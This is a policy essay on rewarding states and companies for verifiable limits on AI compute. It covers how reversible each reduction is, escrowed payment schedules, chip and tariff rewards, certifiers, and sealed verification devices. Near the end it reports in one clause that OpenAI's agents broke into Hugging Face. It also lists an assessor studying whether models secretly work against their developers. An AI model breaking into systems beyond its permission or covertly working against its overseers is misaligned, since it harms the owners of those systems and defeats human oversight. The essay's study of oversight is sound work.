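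The Fund is a better model for AI than the HFC-23 credits because it pays for staying under a fixed ceiling. Its incentives are also easier to reproduce than Iran's, since the recipients mostly want to finish the transition and the Fund pays for substitutes. A country that gives up AI research has no equivalent substitute, so it would probably need larger payments over a longer period.

The Fund's experience in China also suggests that banned production can resume after the last tranche. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close its production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying gases, by 2010. China ended nearly all of it in 2007. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 another team traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The declared factories had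 closed, but someone had apparently started making the gas elsewhere. Scientists could detect this because CFC-11 accumulates in the air, but nothing comparable would reveal secret AI training.

### How hard is each AI step to undo?

The ranking below orders reductions by how easily a recipient could reverse them. It is an inference from how the hardware works, because published work on AI agreements doesn't include such a ranking. The times are rough estimates for 20,000 H100s.

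| Step | What the recipient must do to reverse it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Load the last saved copy of the model and continue | Hours |
| Switch chips off under seal | Break the seals and reconnect the power | Days |
| Move chips to a monitored site | Expel the inspectors or take the chips back | Days to months |
| Destroy chips | Buy, install and test new ones | Months or longer |

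Pausing a training run is the weakest step. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case a machine fails, so a pause loses them almost no work. They can also use the time to fix faults or improve the data. Whoever grants the reward may accept a pause as a sign of good faith, but should give at most a small reward for it.

Restarting switched-off chips takes a little longer, and daily inspections would quickly reveal it. The payer is buying a delay, during which the chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, 20,000 chips restarted after a year could train a model that would have required 60,000 chips when they were switched off. This assumes that research continues on other machines.

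The value of a monitored site depends on where it is. If it is on the recipient's own territory, the government can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, and have the chips running within days. If it is in a neutral country, the recipient would first have to persuade or defeat that country. Moving chips abroad is therefore much closer to giving them up, and the owner would presumably want compensation for the risk of losing them.

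Destruction is the hardest to reverse, but it only removes particular chips. If a state destroys 20,000 of its 100,000 chips while its total compute keeps doubling every six months, it will be back to 100,000 in less than two months. The payer also needs a limit on new purchases, or the destruction will achieve very little. North Korea's cooling tower suggests that the agreement should also cover whatever would take longest to replace. For a data centre that is usually the chips, since a state that demolished the building but kept the chips could install them in another one.

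All four steps leave the finished models untouched. A recipient can copy a model's weights to a drive in minutes. Even if it deletes the original in front of inspectors, they can't prove that no other copy exists. A recipient can also keep using a finished model on far fewer chips than training required, or use it as the starting point for a new run. Researchers will also remember what they learned. Iran's return to enrichment depended on retained knowledge, and an AI developer's knowledge is easier to preserve because much of it is code.

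A payer should therefore not describe any of these steps as ending a capability. A reward can secure a reduction in chips, or a period in which certain chips don't run, but it can't undo a discovery. This is a reason to reward a limit before the recipient trains the model in question, because afterwards the recipient has much less left to offer.

### When to pay once and when to keep paying

A lump sum makes sense when a reduction will last without the recipient's further cooperation. Destroying chips meets this condition, and moving them to a neutral country nearly does. The payer can pay for each batch as soon as inspectors have counted the pieces, as in the ten-step example. It should pay separately for the promise not to replace the chips, because the recipient can break that promise in any later year.

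When the recipient can undo a reduction, the payer should spread payments over time, as with the $700 million a month that Iran received. If the payer gave the state all $400 million on the day it switched off 20,000 chips, the state would have no financial reason to leave them off. If the state instead received $100 million a quarter, it would lose more by restarting the chips than the $85 million they could earn in rent.

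That margin depends on the price of compute. At $100 million a quarter, the payer is offering $5,000 per chip, or $20,000 a year. If the rental price rose from $17,000 to more than $20,000, the state would earn more by restarting. Patel thinks compute might become ten times more expensive in the coming years, so a contract for more than a few months should tie the payment to a published rental price, with a maximum to protect the payer's budget. Rent is also only a minimum estimate of what the chips are worth to a state that wants them for strategic reasons.

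If the provider of a reward fails to deliver it, a state that has switched off its chips can switch them back on and has lost only time, but it cannot recover chips it has destroyed. The state will therefore agree to switch chips off long before it agrees to destroy them. A sensible order is to start with steps that either side can undo, and leave destruction until the provider has built up a record of delivering rewards.

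### A sample schedule

The schedule below is illustrative and doesn't come from any published proposal. It uses the running example and its $400 million reward. Access rights and the rules for alarms apply from the first day.

| Time | Step | Evidence needed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The payer puts $400 million in escrow | Confirmation from the escrow holder | Nothing |
| Month 1 | The state declares its chips, their sites and their uses | Serial numbers matched to sales records, random visits, older electricity bills and cloud invoices, an estimate of possible undeclared chips | $10 million |
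| Month 2 | It switches off 2,000 chips as a trial | Seals, a fall of about 2 megawatts, one unannounced visit | Nothing |
| Month 3 | It switches off the other 18,000 | Seals and cameras, a total fall of about 20 megawatts | $10 million |
| Months 6, 9, 12 and 15 | It keeps them off and trains on no more than 20,000 others, including any it rents | Daily rounds, meter records, checks on the connections between inference chips, updated chip accounts, a search for hidden sites | $85 million each time |
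| Month 18 | The verifier closes the accounts | No open alarms, every declared chip accounted for, a final period for whistleblowers | $40 million |

The declaration earns only a small payment, because the state can exaggerate it and has not yet reduced anything. If inspectors later find it false, the state forfeits everything left in escrow. The trial in month 2 earns nothing, but it lets both sides find faults in the seals and meters while few chips are involved.

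The amounts follow the rule that the money still to come should always exceed the cost of completing the agreement. When all 20,000 chips are off, the state has $380 million left to earn, and the year ahead without them will cost it $340 million at Patel's price. After each quarterly payment, the remaining reward is still $40 million more than the remaining cost. Paying $80 million by month 3 would break the rule, because the state would then have only $320 million to gain from a year that costs it $340 million.

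The final $40 million also gives the state a reason to comply during the last quarter, when it would otherwise have no later payment to lose. This is enough to discourage a small violation but not a valuable one. A payer who feared a secret training run in the final months could hold back more, but the state would then want a larger total to compensate for the delay.

When the year ends, the state may restart its chips. The payer could offer to renew the quarterly payments or to pay a separate lump sum for destroying the chips. It should decide on the offer before month 15, because once the chips are running again, the state will have regained its leverage and the payer will have spent nearly all its money.

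## Which rewards can be offered without undoing the limit?

The sample schedule pays in dollars, but a government may have more attractive rewards to offer. It could cut tariffs, license exports of AI chips or let the recipient use its best models. Some of these rewards would help the recipient rebuild the capacity it had just given up.

Four tests help to compare rewards. A reward should add as little as possible to the recipient's AI capacity. The payer should be able to withhold it or take it back. It should be worth more to the recipient than what the payer gives up to provide it. The payer should also be able to deliver it in installments. The ratings below are inferences, mostly from how each reward works.

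| Reward | Does it add AI capacity? | Can the payer withhold or recover it? | Cost to the payer against worth to the recipient | Can it be divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Indirectly, if it buys or rents chips | Easy to withhold, hard to recover | About equal | Into any amounts |
| Tariff relief | Very little | The payer can restore the tariff on future trade | Often costs less than it is worth | By product or by month |
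| Market access | Indirectly, through higher revenue | Yes, but customers suffer too | Cheap for the payer, though not for its own firms | By product or contract |
| Chip export licences | Directly | Only before delivery | No cash cost, but a smaller lead | By batch |
| Access to models | Yes, if it speeds up research | At once, unless the payer hands over the weights | Cheap to provide, valuable to receive | By model or amount of use |
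| Shared safety research | Somewhat | Not once shared | Both sides benefit | By project |
| Public support for companies | Depends on the form | Future support only | Varies | By year or contract |

### Exchanging old chips for new ones

Chips are the reward most likely to undo the limit. Suppose a state has 200,000 H100-equivalents, half of them training models and half serving customers. It switches off 50,000 of the training chips, and in return the payer licenses the sale of 50,000 new ones. The result depends on the conditions attached:

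| Condition | Chips in training afterwards | Chips serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The new chips may only serve customers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, and the state may train on no more than 50,000 chips in total | 50,000 | 150,000 |

New chips granted without conditions would undo the reduction by replacing the old ones. Sending them to a monitored site and restricting them to inference is necessary but not enough. The state can move half its customers onto the new chips, then train on the 50,000 old chips this frees. Inspectors at the monitored site would find nothing wrong. The reduction lasts only if the agreement also limits training on every other chip the state owns or rents.

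Even then, if the state expelled the inspectors and restarted everything, it would have 250,000 chips instead of the 200,000 it started with. The provider could avoid this by requiring the state to destroy the 50,000 old chips before the new ones arrive. Alternatively, the new chips could stay in a neutral country, where the state would use them remotely. The host could cut off access within hours, so the provider would keep control of the reward after delivering it.

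The contract should also count computing capacity rather than chips. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips provides more than two H100-equivalents of computing capacity, so a one-for-one exchange would more than double the state's capacity. Even a count in H100-equivalents leaves out some improvements. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has about 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which makes it better at running large models.

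### Why cash is a weaker form of the same problem

The recipient could also use cash to replace the chips it switched off. The $400 million in the running example would more than cover a year's rent on 20,000 H100s, or buy about 12,900 at the 2025 purchase price.

A state could spend a cash reward on chips, but it would still have to find a seller, wait for delivery and avoid leaving records that a verifier could trace. It may also prefer to spend the money on something else. Requiring it to spend the reward on hospitals wouldn't help much, because it could then move its existing hospital budget to chips. A limit on total training chips, including rented ones, is easier to check than a rule about how a state spends its money.

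Cash adds little computing capacity for a rich recipient, because chips are scarcer than money. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. The $400 million is about 1% of that. It wouldn't greatly expand such companies' capacity, but it probably wouldn't persuade them to give up much.

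### The H200 licences

The United States has recently tried offering chips as a trade concession. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, buyers had to pass checks, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Chips shipped to China through the United States faced a 25% tariff, which gave the US government its share of the sales.

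None of these conditions limited what China could train, so the licences are evidence about offering chips as a concession, but not about offering them in return for restraint. The US government was also earning money from the concession.

Very few chips shipped at first. By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Tech Times reported that none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was describing total exports to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

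The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted firms to buy from domestic suppliers and issued guidance that led them to pause their orders. Chinese officials also suspected tampering because the chips were routed through the United States, according to Tech Times. The first deliveries under Beijing's own import licences came in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting approval.

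On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

A contract that offers chips has to specify what counts as delivery. If the government offering the chips licenses a shipment and the recipient's customs officers block it, that government will say it has kept its promise, but the recipient's companies will still have no chips. The simplest rule would count the tranche as delivered once the chips reach an agreed warehouse. The recipient would then bear the consequences of its own import policy.

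Chinese companies valued H200 chips highly. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, or $75,000 more than before. If scarcity explains the whole increase, permission to import 50,000 chips could be worth up to $3.75 billion to the buyers. The actual value would be lower, because a delivery that large would reduce the price.

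Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Tech Times, argued that selling more chips to China leaves fewer for US firms and shrinks the US lead. That lead also protects the United States if an agreement fails, so offering chips as a reward gives up some of that protection.

Chips are also difficult to offer as a reward because China wants to use them for training. According to a report cited by CNA, officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. Whoever offers the reward would want imported chips restricted to inference. That restriction would make the chips safe to offer but remove much of their appeal.

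The licences also show why inspectors should visit a site before chips arrive. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the Commerce Department approved a buyer, New Matrix, although The New York Times found no apparent activity at its listed address. Two analysts told the newspaper they suspected the company was a front.

### Beijing's objections to restraint

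In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for the United States to seek international limits with China. He also wanted Washington to curb China's AI capabilities. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the idea. According to The Insider's summary of a Washington Post report, a ministry spokesman accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation. A column in the state newspaper Global Times said the real aims were to preserve US dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, complained that some countries cited national security to deny others advanced technology, and pointed to US chip controls.

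Chinese experts have also objected in principle to slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, another senior adviser, said evidence and market forces should set the pace. Both advisers saw room to cooperate on safety.

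Relaxing chip controls would answer Chen's complaint, yet Beijing has held back most of the chips Washington approved. The two positions are consistent if Beijing's main concern is dependence on the United States. Whoever offers a reward wants to be able to withdraw it, but a government worried about dependence will value the reward less because it can be withdrawn.

China might value a role in writing the rules more highly. Its top diplomat, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to develop and govern AI together and discuss standards that could apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A seat on the body that sets the limits would cost little and give China no additional chips. But a seat is hard to grant in stages, and hard to take away without ending the agreement.

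### Tariffs, models and help for companies

Tariff relief does well on most of the tests. It adds little to AI capacity unless it covers chips or servers, and the payer can restore the tariffs if the recipient stops complying, as it can with sanctions on Iran. The United States and China already have a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and a framework for reducing tariffs, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* puts at $30 billion. If the framework covered $30 billion of goods a year, cutting the tariff on them by ten percentage points would save up to $3 billion a year. A truce with an expiry date also suits payment in stages, because the payer can decline to renew it.

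CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the tariff deal as unfinished. If tariff relief also became a reward for complying with AI limits, a dispute over soybeans could delay relief the recipient had earned. The relief would also benefit exporters, who are rarely the companies that switched off their chips. The recipient government would have to compensate those companies itself or order them to comply.

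Market access could reward a company more directly. For example, a government might let a foreign AI company sell to its public services as long as the company stayed under its research limit. But the company could spend the extra revenue on more chips, so this reward has the same weakness as cash.

Access to a finished model could replace some of what a recipient loses by not training its own. The payer can discount it, set a monthly allowance and cut it off immediately. But the recipient might use the model to write code for its own experiments, or train a new model on the answers it gives (distillation). IFP wants US agencies to help companies prevent distillation by foreign rivals. A payer that offered model access would need similar safeguards, and it should never hand over the weights.

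Shared safety research is much less useful as an instalment of the reward, because nobody can take back a published result. It still belongs in the agreement, because a verified joint safety programme made cooperation last longer in Gan's model, and because the party granting the reward benefits if the recipient's models are safer.

Governments can also support companies at home. IFP recommends expanding the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build, but using either as a reward for restraint would later add computing capacity. A promise to buy inference would be safer. Suppose a company moves 20,000 chips from research to serving customers and worries that it won't find enough of them. Renting all the chips for a year at Patel's price would cost the government $340 million. If the government guaranteed to rent only the unused chips, and the company found customers for 80%,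 the cost would be $68 million. The company would need to show that it had tried to find customers, because otherwise it could leave the chips idle at public expense.

### The 1993 uranium purchase

The United States has paid a rival to give up military material. Under an agreement signed in February 1993, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and diluted it into fuel for power stations. The American company USEC paid for the fuel after delivery and sold it to electricity companies. Russia had earned about $17 billion by the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

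The purchase passed all four tests. The money helped the Russian state, but the diluted uranium was no longer usable in weapons. The buyer could stop paying if deliveries stopped, and it received fuel worth roughly what it paid. The deal divided naturally into tranches, one per shipment. American monitors visited the Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured the uranium as it was blended. The monitors could be more confident that weapons-grade material had been diluted than that it had come from dismantled warheads.

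The arrangement still nearly broke down over money. USEC paid for enriching the uranium, but the two sides hadn't agreed on how Russia would sell the natural uranium that the fuel also contained. Russia suspended deliveries in 1998 and resumed them after a settlement in 1999.

AI chips can't be diluted the way uranium can. Slow connections between racks are the nearest equivalent, but a technician can replace a cable far more easily than a state can enrich uranium again. The Soviet Union had also stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons before the deal, so Russia wasn't replacing what it sold. But chip factories keep producing, so a recipient could sell its old chips to buy better ones.

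American power stations could burn the fuel without adding to the US arsenal, whereas a rival that bought the recipient's chips would increase its own AI capacity. A neutral fund would be a better buyer, partly because a competing government that owed the reward would have an extra incentive to cheat.

Such a fund might recover much of its money. Buying 50,000 H100s at the 2025 price would cost about $1.55 billion, and renting them out for inference could bring in $850 million a year before electricity and staff. Destroying the chips would lose the fund the full price, but would be much harder to reverse than renting them out. The fund would have to act quickly in either case, because chips lose value with each new generation. A 20-year delivery schedule would make no sense for them, though it can for uranium, which keeps for decades.

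### AI proposals that offer benefits

Draft AI agreements offer rewards mainly for joining. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, members could generally buy AI chips from one another, subject to tracking, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. They describe the ability to make and own chips without a hostile response as "a positive incentive to join". The treaty would require all but small groups of chips to be in monitored facilities and would limit training on them, so this reward largely meets the conditions in the chip example.

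Scher and colleagues are more cautious about the machines that make chips. Selling these, even to a member, would need the agreement of every state on the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China. They worry that a country could join, build its own supply chain and then leave. Its factories could keep producing chips for many years, although each chip is useful for only a few. By the same reasoning, whoever grants rewards should avoid offering manufacturing equipment, even though a government worried about dependence would probably value it most.

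Their treaty could also involve payments to companies. They note that the US government could take over privately owned chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires compensation. But the owners would receive this money for lost property, not for a verified reduction.

IFP comes closer to rewarding companies for changing what they do. The incentives it proposes above its risk threshold would cover staff as well as compute, and also favour work that helps society withstand AI's effects. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe these incentives only in general terms, and say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They also want tighter controls on chip exports to China, partly to increase American leverage in negotiations. The United States could offer chips as a concession later only if it had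 withheld them until then.

The AI Futures Project discusses a system that would reward lower risk instead of lower compute. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and they could advance when they had a strong safety case. But risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse the system. Similarly, a payer could refuse to pay a tranche by disputing the assessment.

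### Does payment reward those who threatened to race?

A payment for stopping may go to whichever state caused the most alarm, because a state that held back out of caution has no huge cluster to give up. It may also encourage other states to start building. If paying one state $400 million led four more to announce clusters and demand the same, the bill would reach $2 billion, much of it for projects that nobody would otherwise have started. A scheme that pays only for reductions therefore fails one of IFP's criteria for any policy, that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

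The main reply is that many recipients aren't making threats. A company that bought chips to run a lawful business loses income when it switches them off, and paying for that loss is closer to compensation than to ransom. Similarly, the United States bought uranium from Soviet warheads, but the Soviet Union hadn't built them to sell the uranium. The distinction depends on whether the recipient would have built the capacity without an offer of payment, which is the additionality test again. Using a baseline from before the talks excludes most capacity built to collect the reward.

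The problem is harder when a government really intends to race and demands money to stop. Paying may still be better than racing, but that will be equally true the next time the government makes the demand. A payer can limit repeated demands by fixing the total reward in advance and refusing to renegotiate, though it may struggle to keep that promise if the danger is serious enough.

Paying everyone who stays below the limit would be fairer to cautious countries, but it would also spend money on states that had nothing to reduce. The payer could partly resolve this conflict by offering access to models, safety research and monitored chips to every country that accepts the limit, since each additional member costs relatively little, and reserving cash for recipients with documented losses. A cautious country would qualify for the general benefits immediately, without having to build anything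 first.

Penalties for staying outside a treaty also reduce what a country can gain by threatening to race. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a country that stayed out would lose access to imported chips and might face sanctions. This would put real pressure on a small state that buys all its chips abroad, but much less on the United States or China, the two countries whose restraint matters most.

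## Who should certify compliance, and how much may they see?

Every reward requires someone to certify that the recipient has earned it. In the sample schedule, each quarterly certificate releases $85 million, so the certifiers will come under pressure. The recipient wants a pass, while a payer that has changed governments or run short of money may want an excuse to withhold payment. Both may also prefer a false pass to a failed deal. For example, two presidents who have presented the agreement as a triumph will not welcome a report that 300 chips are missing. A false pass mainly harms outsiders, such as a rival government that is holding back its own research because it trusts the certificate.

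### Separating evidence, judgment and payment

Certification involves three tasks: gathering evidence, judging whether it meets the contract's conditions, and releasing the reward. If one body does all three, anyone who wants to change the payment has a reason to pressure the people gathering the evidence. If separate bodies do them, a payer that wants to save the deal can openly accept weak evidence. For example, it might release the money at 77% confidence without asking anyone to certify a higher figure, which would mislead a rival government.

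The work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria shows how separating fact-finding from assigning blame can protect evidence-gathering. From 2014, its fact-finding mission established whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint body with the United Nations assigned blame until 2017, when Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. The fact-finding mission continued because it didn't depend on the joint body's mandate. In 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible.

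The escrow holder should have the least discretion. It should confirm only that the certificate is genuine and that no appeal is open, and then pay.

### Four possible certifiers

A rival state has the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, in which bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

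At Votkinsk and in Utah, each side knew the other could retaliate for unfair treatment, and neither earned money by reporting a violation. By contrast, a rival that also owes the reward saves $85 million whenever it rules that the recipient has not complied. Even a rival that pays nothing may want a violation on record to justify restarting its own programme. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt computation on them at any time. A government with that power would have less need of a certificate, but it could also threaten a halt to win concessions unrelated to AI.

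A joint commission, with members from both sides, suits disputes about what the agreement means, but it can easily deadlock. In 1983 the United States began to complain about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty's commission could not overrule either party, and Moscow admitted the breach only in 1989. The 2015 Iran deal avoided this problem with an eight-member commission in which five votes could settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. The whole process could take at most 24 days. But the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, so Iran could lose even with Russian and Chinese support. A recipient of rewards will check whether it could be outvoted in the same way before it signs.

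An international body can employ its own inspectors and give the final judgment to its member governments. At the IAEA, inspectors report to the director general, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has failed to comply. In September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The agency's standard safeguards agreement also lets the board refer a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors are merely "not able to verify" that it has diverted no nuclear material. The state therefore bears the risk of missing evidence, as a recipient would under a reward scheme. A state can take many other disputes with the agency to arbitration, but it can't appeal this finding.

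Multilateral treaties in the Uppsala database use inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral treaties do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But the database records what governments were willing to sign, so it can't show which inspectors caught more cheats. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to recruit at the $80,000–130,000 a year that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn, because senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000–3 million. A large reward scheme could probably afford to compete, since twenty engineers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 5% of the reward in the running example.

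When the recipient is a company, the parties could hire a private auditor. This is the quickest arrangement to set up, but the auditor may depend on the company for future work and may need new legal rights. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside an AI lab.

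When the recipient is a state, the best compromise is probably a jointly governed secretariat whose staff work for neither side. The secretariat would gather evidence for a separate panel to judge. The rival could submit its own intelligence and request inspections but would have no vote on the payment.

### Inspections without an accuser

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge inspections", which have never been used even though they are hard to block. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser also risks retaliation, and embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. In a reward scheme,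 an accusation from the payer would look like an attempt to avoid paying.

A proposal that came out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 would create an inspectorate to monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in this evidence could automatically trigger an on-site inspection, so no one would have to make an accusation first. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important facilities and respond to requests from governments.

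This would solve a political problem and stop a payer from claiming to be suspicious whenever it was convenient. However, the inspectorate would have to decide how unusual a reading must be to trigger a visit. One reading a day at each of the state's four data centres would produce 1,460 readings a year. A 1% false-alarm rate would send inspectors out unnecessarily about 15 times a year. A 0.1% rate would do so only once or twice, but it would also miss more violations. Governments would presumably argue about this threshold instead of about accusations, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating it among the work still to be done.

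A recipient that knows the threshold for an automatic inspection can keep its cheating just below it. But if the threshold is secret, the recipient can't tell whether an inspection was really automatic. The verifier could solve this by putting the threshold in a sealed record before each quarter and opening the record if anyone disputes a visit. Random visits would also help, because a visit then wouldn't imply an accusation.

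Automatic triggers are weaker against undeclared sites, whose operators report no data and which may look like ordinary factories on the electricity grid. Triggers also can't force a government to admit inspectors. The contract should treat a trigger as a reason to inspect, but never as enough on its own to withhold payment. A refusal to admit the inspectors should be a reason to withhold it.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

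In 1963, Moscow offered three test-ban inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The dispute was partly about spying. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site, and each visit would have let a foreign team look around. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 6% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 14%. Without other evidence, neither would have come close to proving compliance, and seven inspections would have more than doubled the exposure to spying compared with three.

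Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) think arms control is so rare partly because monitoring can endanger the state being monitored. As War on the Rocks summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war. This conflict is worst when satellites and other outside methods aren't enough, and when permitted and forbidden work share a building. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access than the other can safely give.

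Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology to show how much the physical form of a technology matters. Silos are large, stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable commercial processes. AI falls between the two. A data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who came only to check a training limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces.

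A reward can slightly widen the range of acceptable agreements. A company may disclose commercial secrets for enough money, particularly to an auditor who is barred from working for its competitors. A government is much less likely to sell information that could help an enemy identify which building to bomb.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this conflict through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit access to rooms the inspectors choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. Similarly, in the agreement imagined in *War on the Rocks*, a secretariat governed by both countries would normally receive narrow records of chip use and would ask for managed access only if the evidence suggested a violation.

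### Sealed devices and yes-or-no reports

Engineers can also limit what information leaves the site. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only a pass or fail, for instance with a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices for nuclear warhead material between 1996 and 2002 but never put them into service. A device in a data centre could similarly examine logs and network traffic and report only whether the site had stayed within its limit.

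A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, so four data centres that each report once a quarter would reveal no more than 16 bits a year. If they reported every hour, they could reveal about 35,000 bits, which might be enough to show when large jobs start and fail. War on the Rocks warns that even a series of summary reports could expose the pace of a lab's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

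Infrequent reports protect secrets but delay warnings. With quarterly reports, if a state cheated on the first day of a quarter, its rival would get no warning for three months, which is 25% of the initial response window in Gan's model. The device could instead send a signal only when it detected a violation, and do so immediately, but the rival could not tell whether silence meant compliance or a broken device.

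Each side also has to trust the device. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the verifier worries that the host has rigged it to report compliance falsely. Random selection can help. Suppose the host builds 20 identical devices for its four data centres, and the verifier picks one at random for each centre and takes the other 16 apart. If the host has rigged one device, it has an 80% chance of being taken apart and only a 5% chance of being installed where the host plans to cheat. The host can run the same kind of test for hidden transmitters before installation. Random selection doesn't help if every device has the same flaw and nobody recognises it.

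An article in *War on the Rocks* calls for "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a technically skilled state. It also argues that progress on one problem can worsen another. Better analysis detects more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data. If the parties restrict the data, opponents at home can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

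Even a perfect device checks only what its designers chose to check. A green light for four declared buildings doesn't rule out a violation in a fifth. A red light may result from a violation, a failed sensor or an ordinary rounding difference, and an inspector who sees only the light can't tell which. The recipient can settle the matter by opening more of its records, if it values the $85 million more than the secrets in them. The payer also needs to know how often a green light is wrong. The parties can measure that error rate on test data and publish it without revealing anything about the site.

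### What AI companies allow today

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on how models behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method.

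The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

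OpenAI has gone further than the accord requires in describing what outsiders may do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four outside organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
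| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
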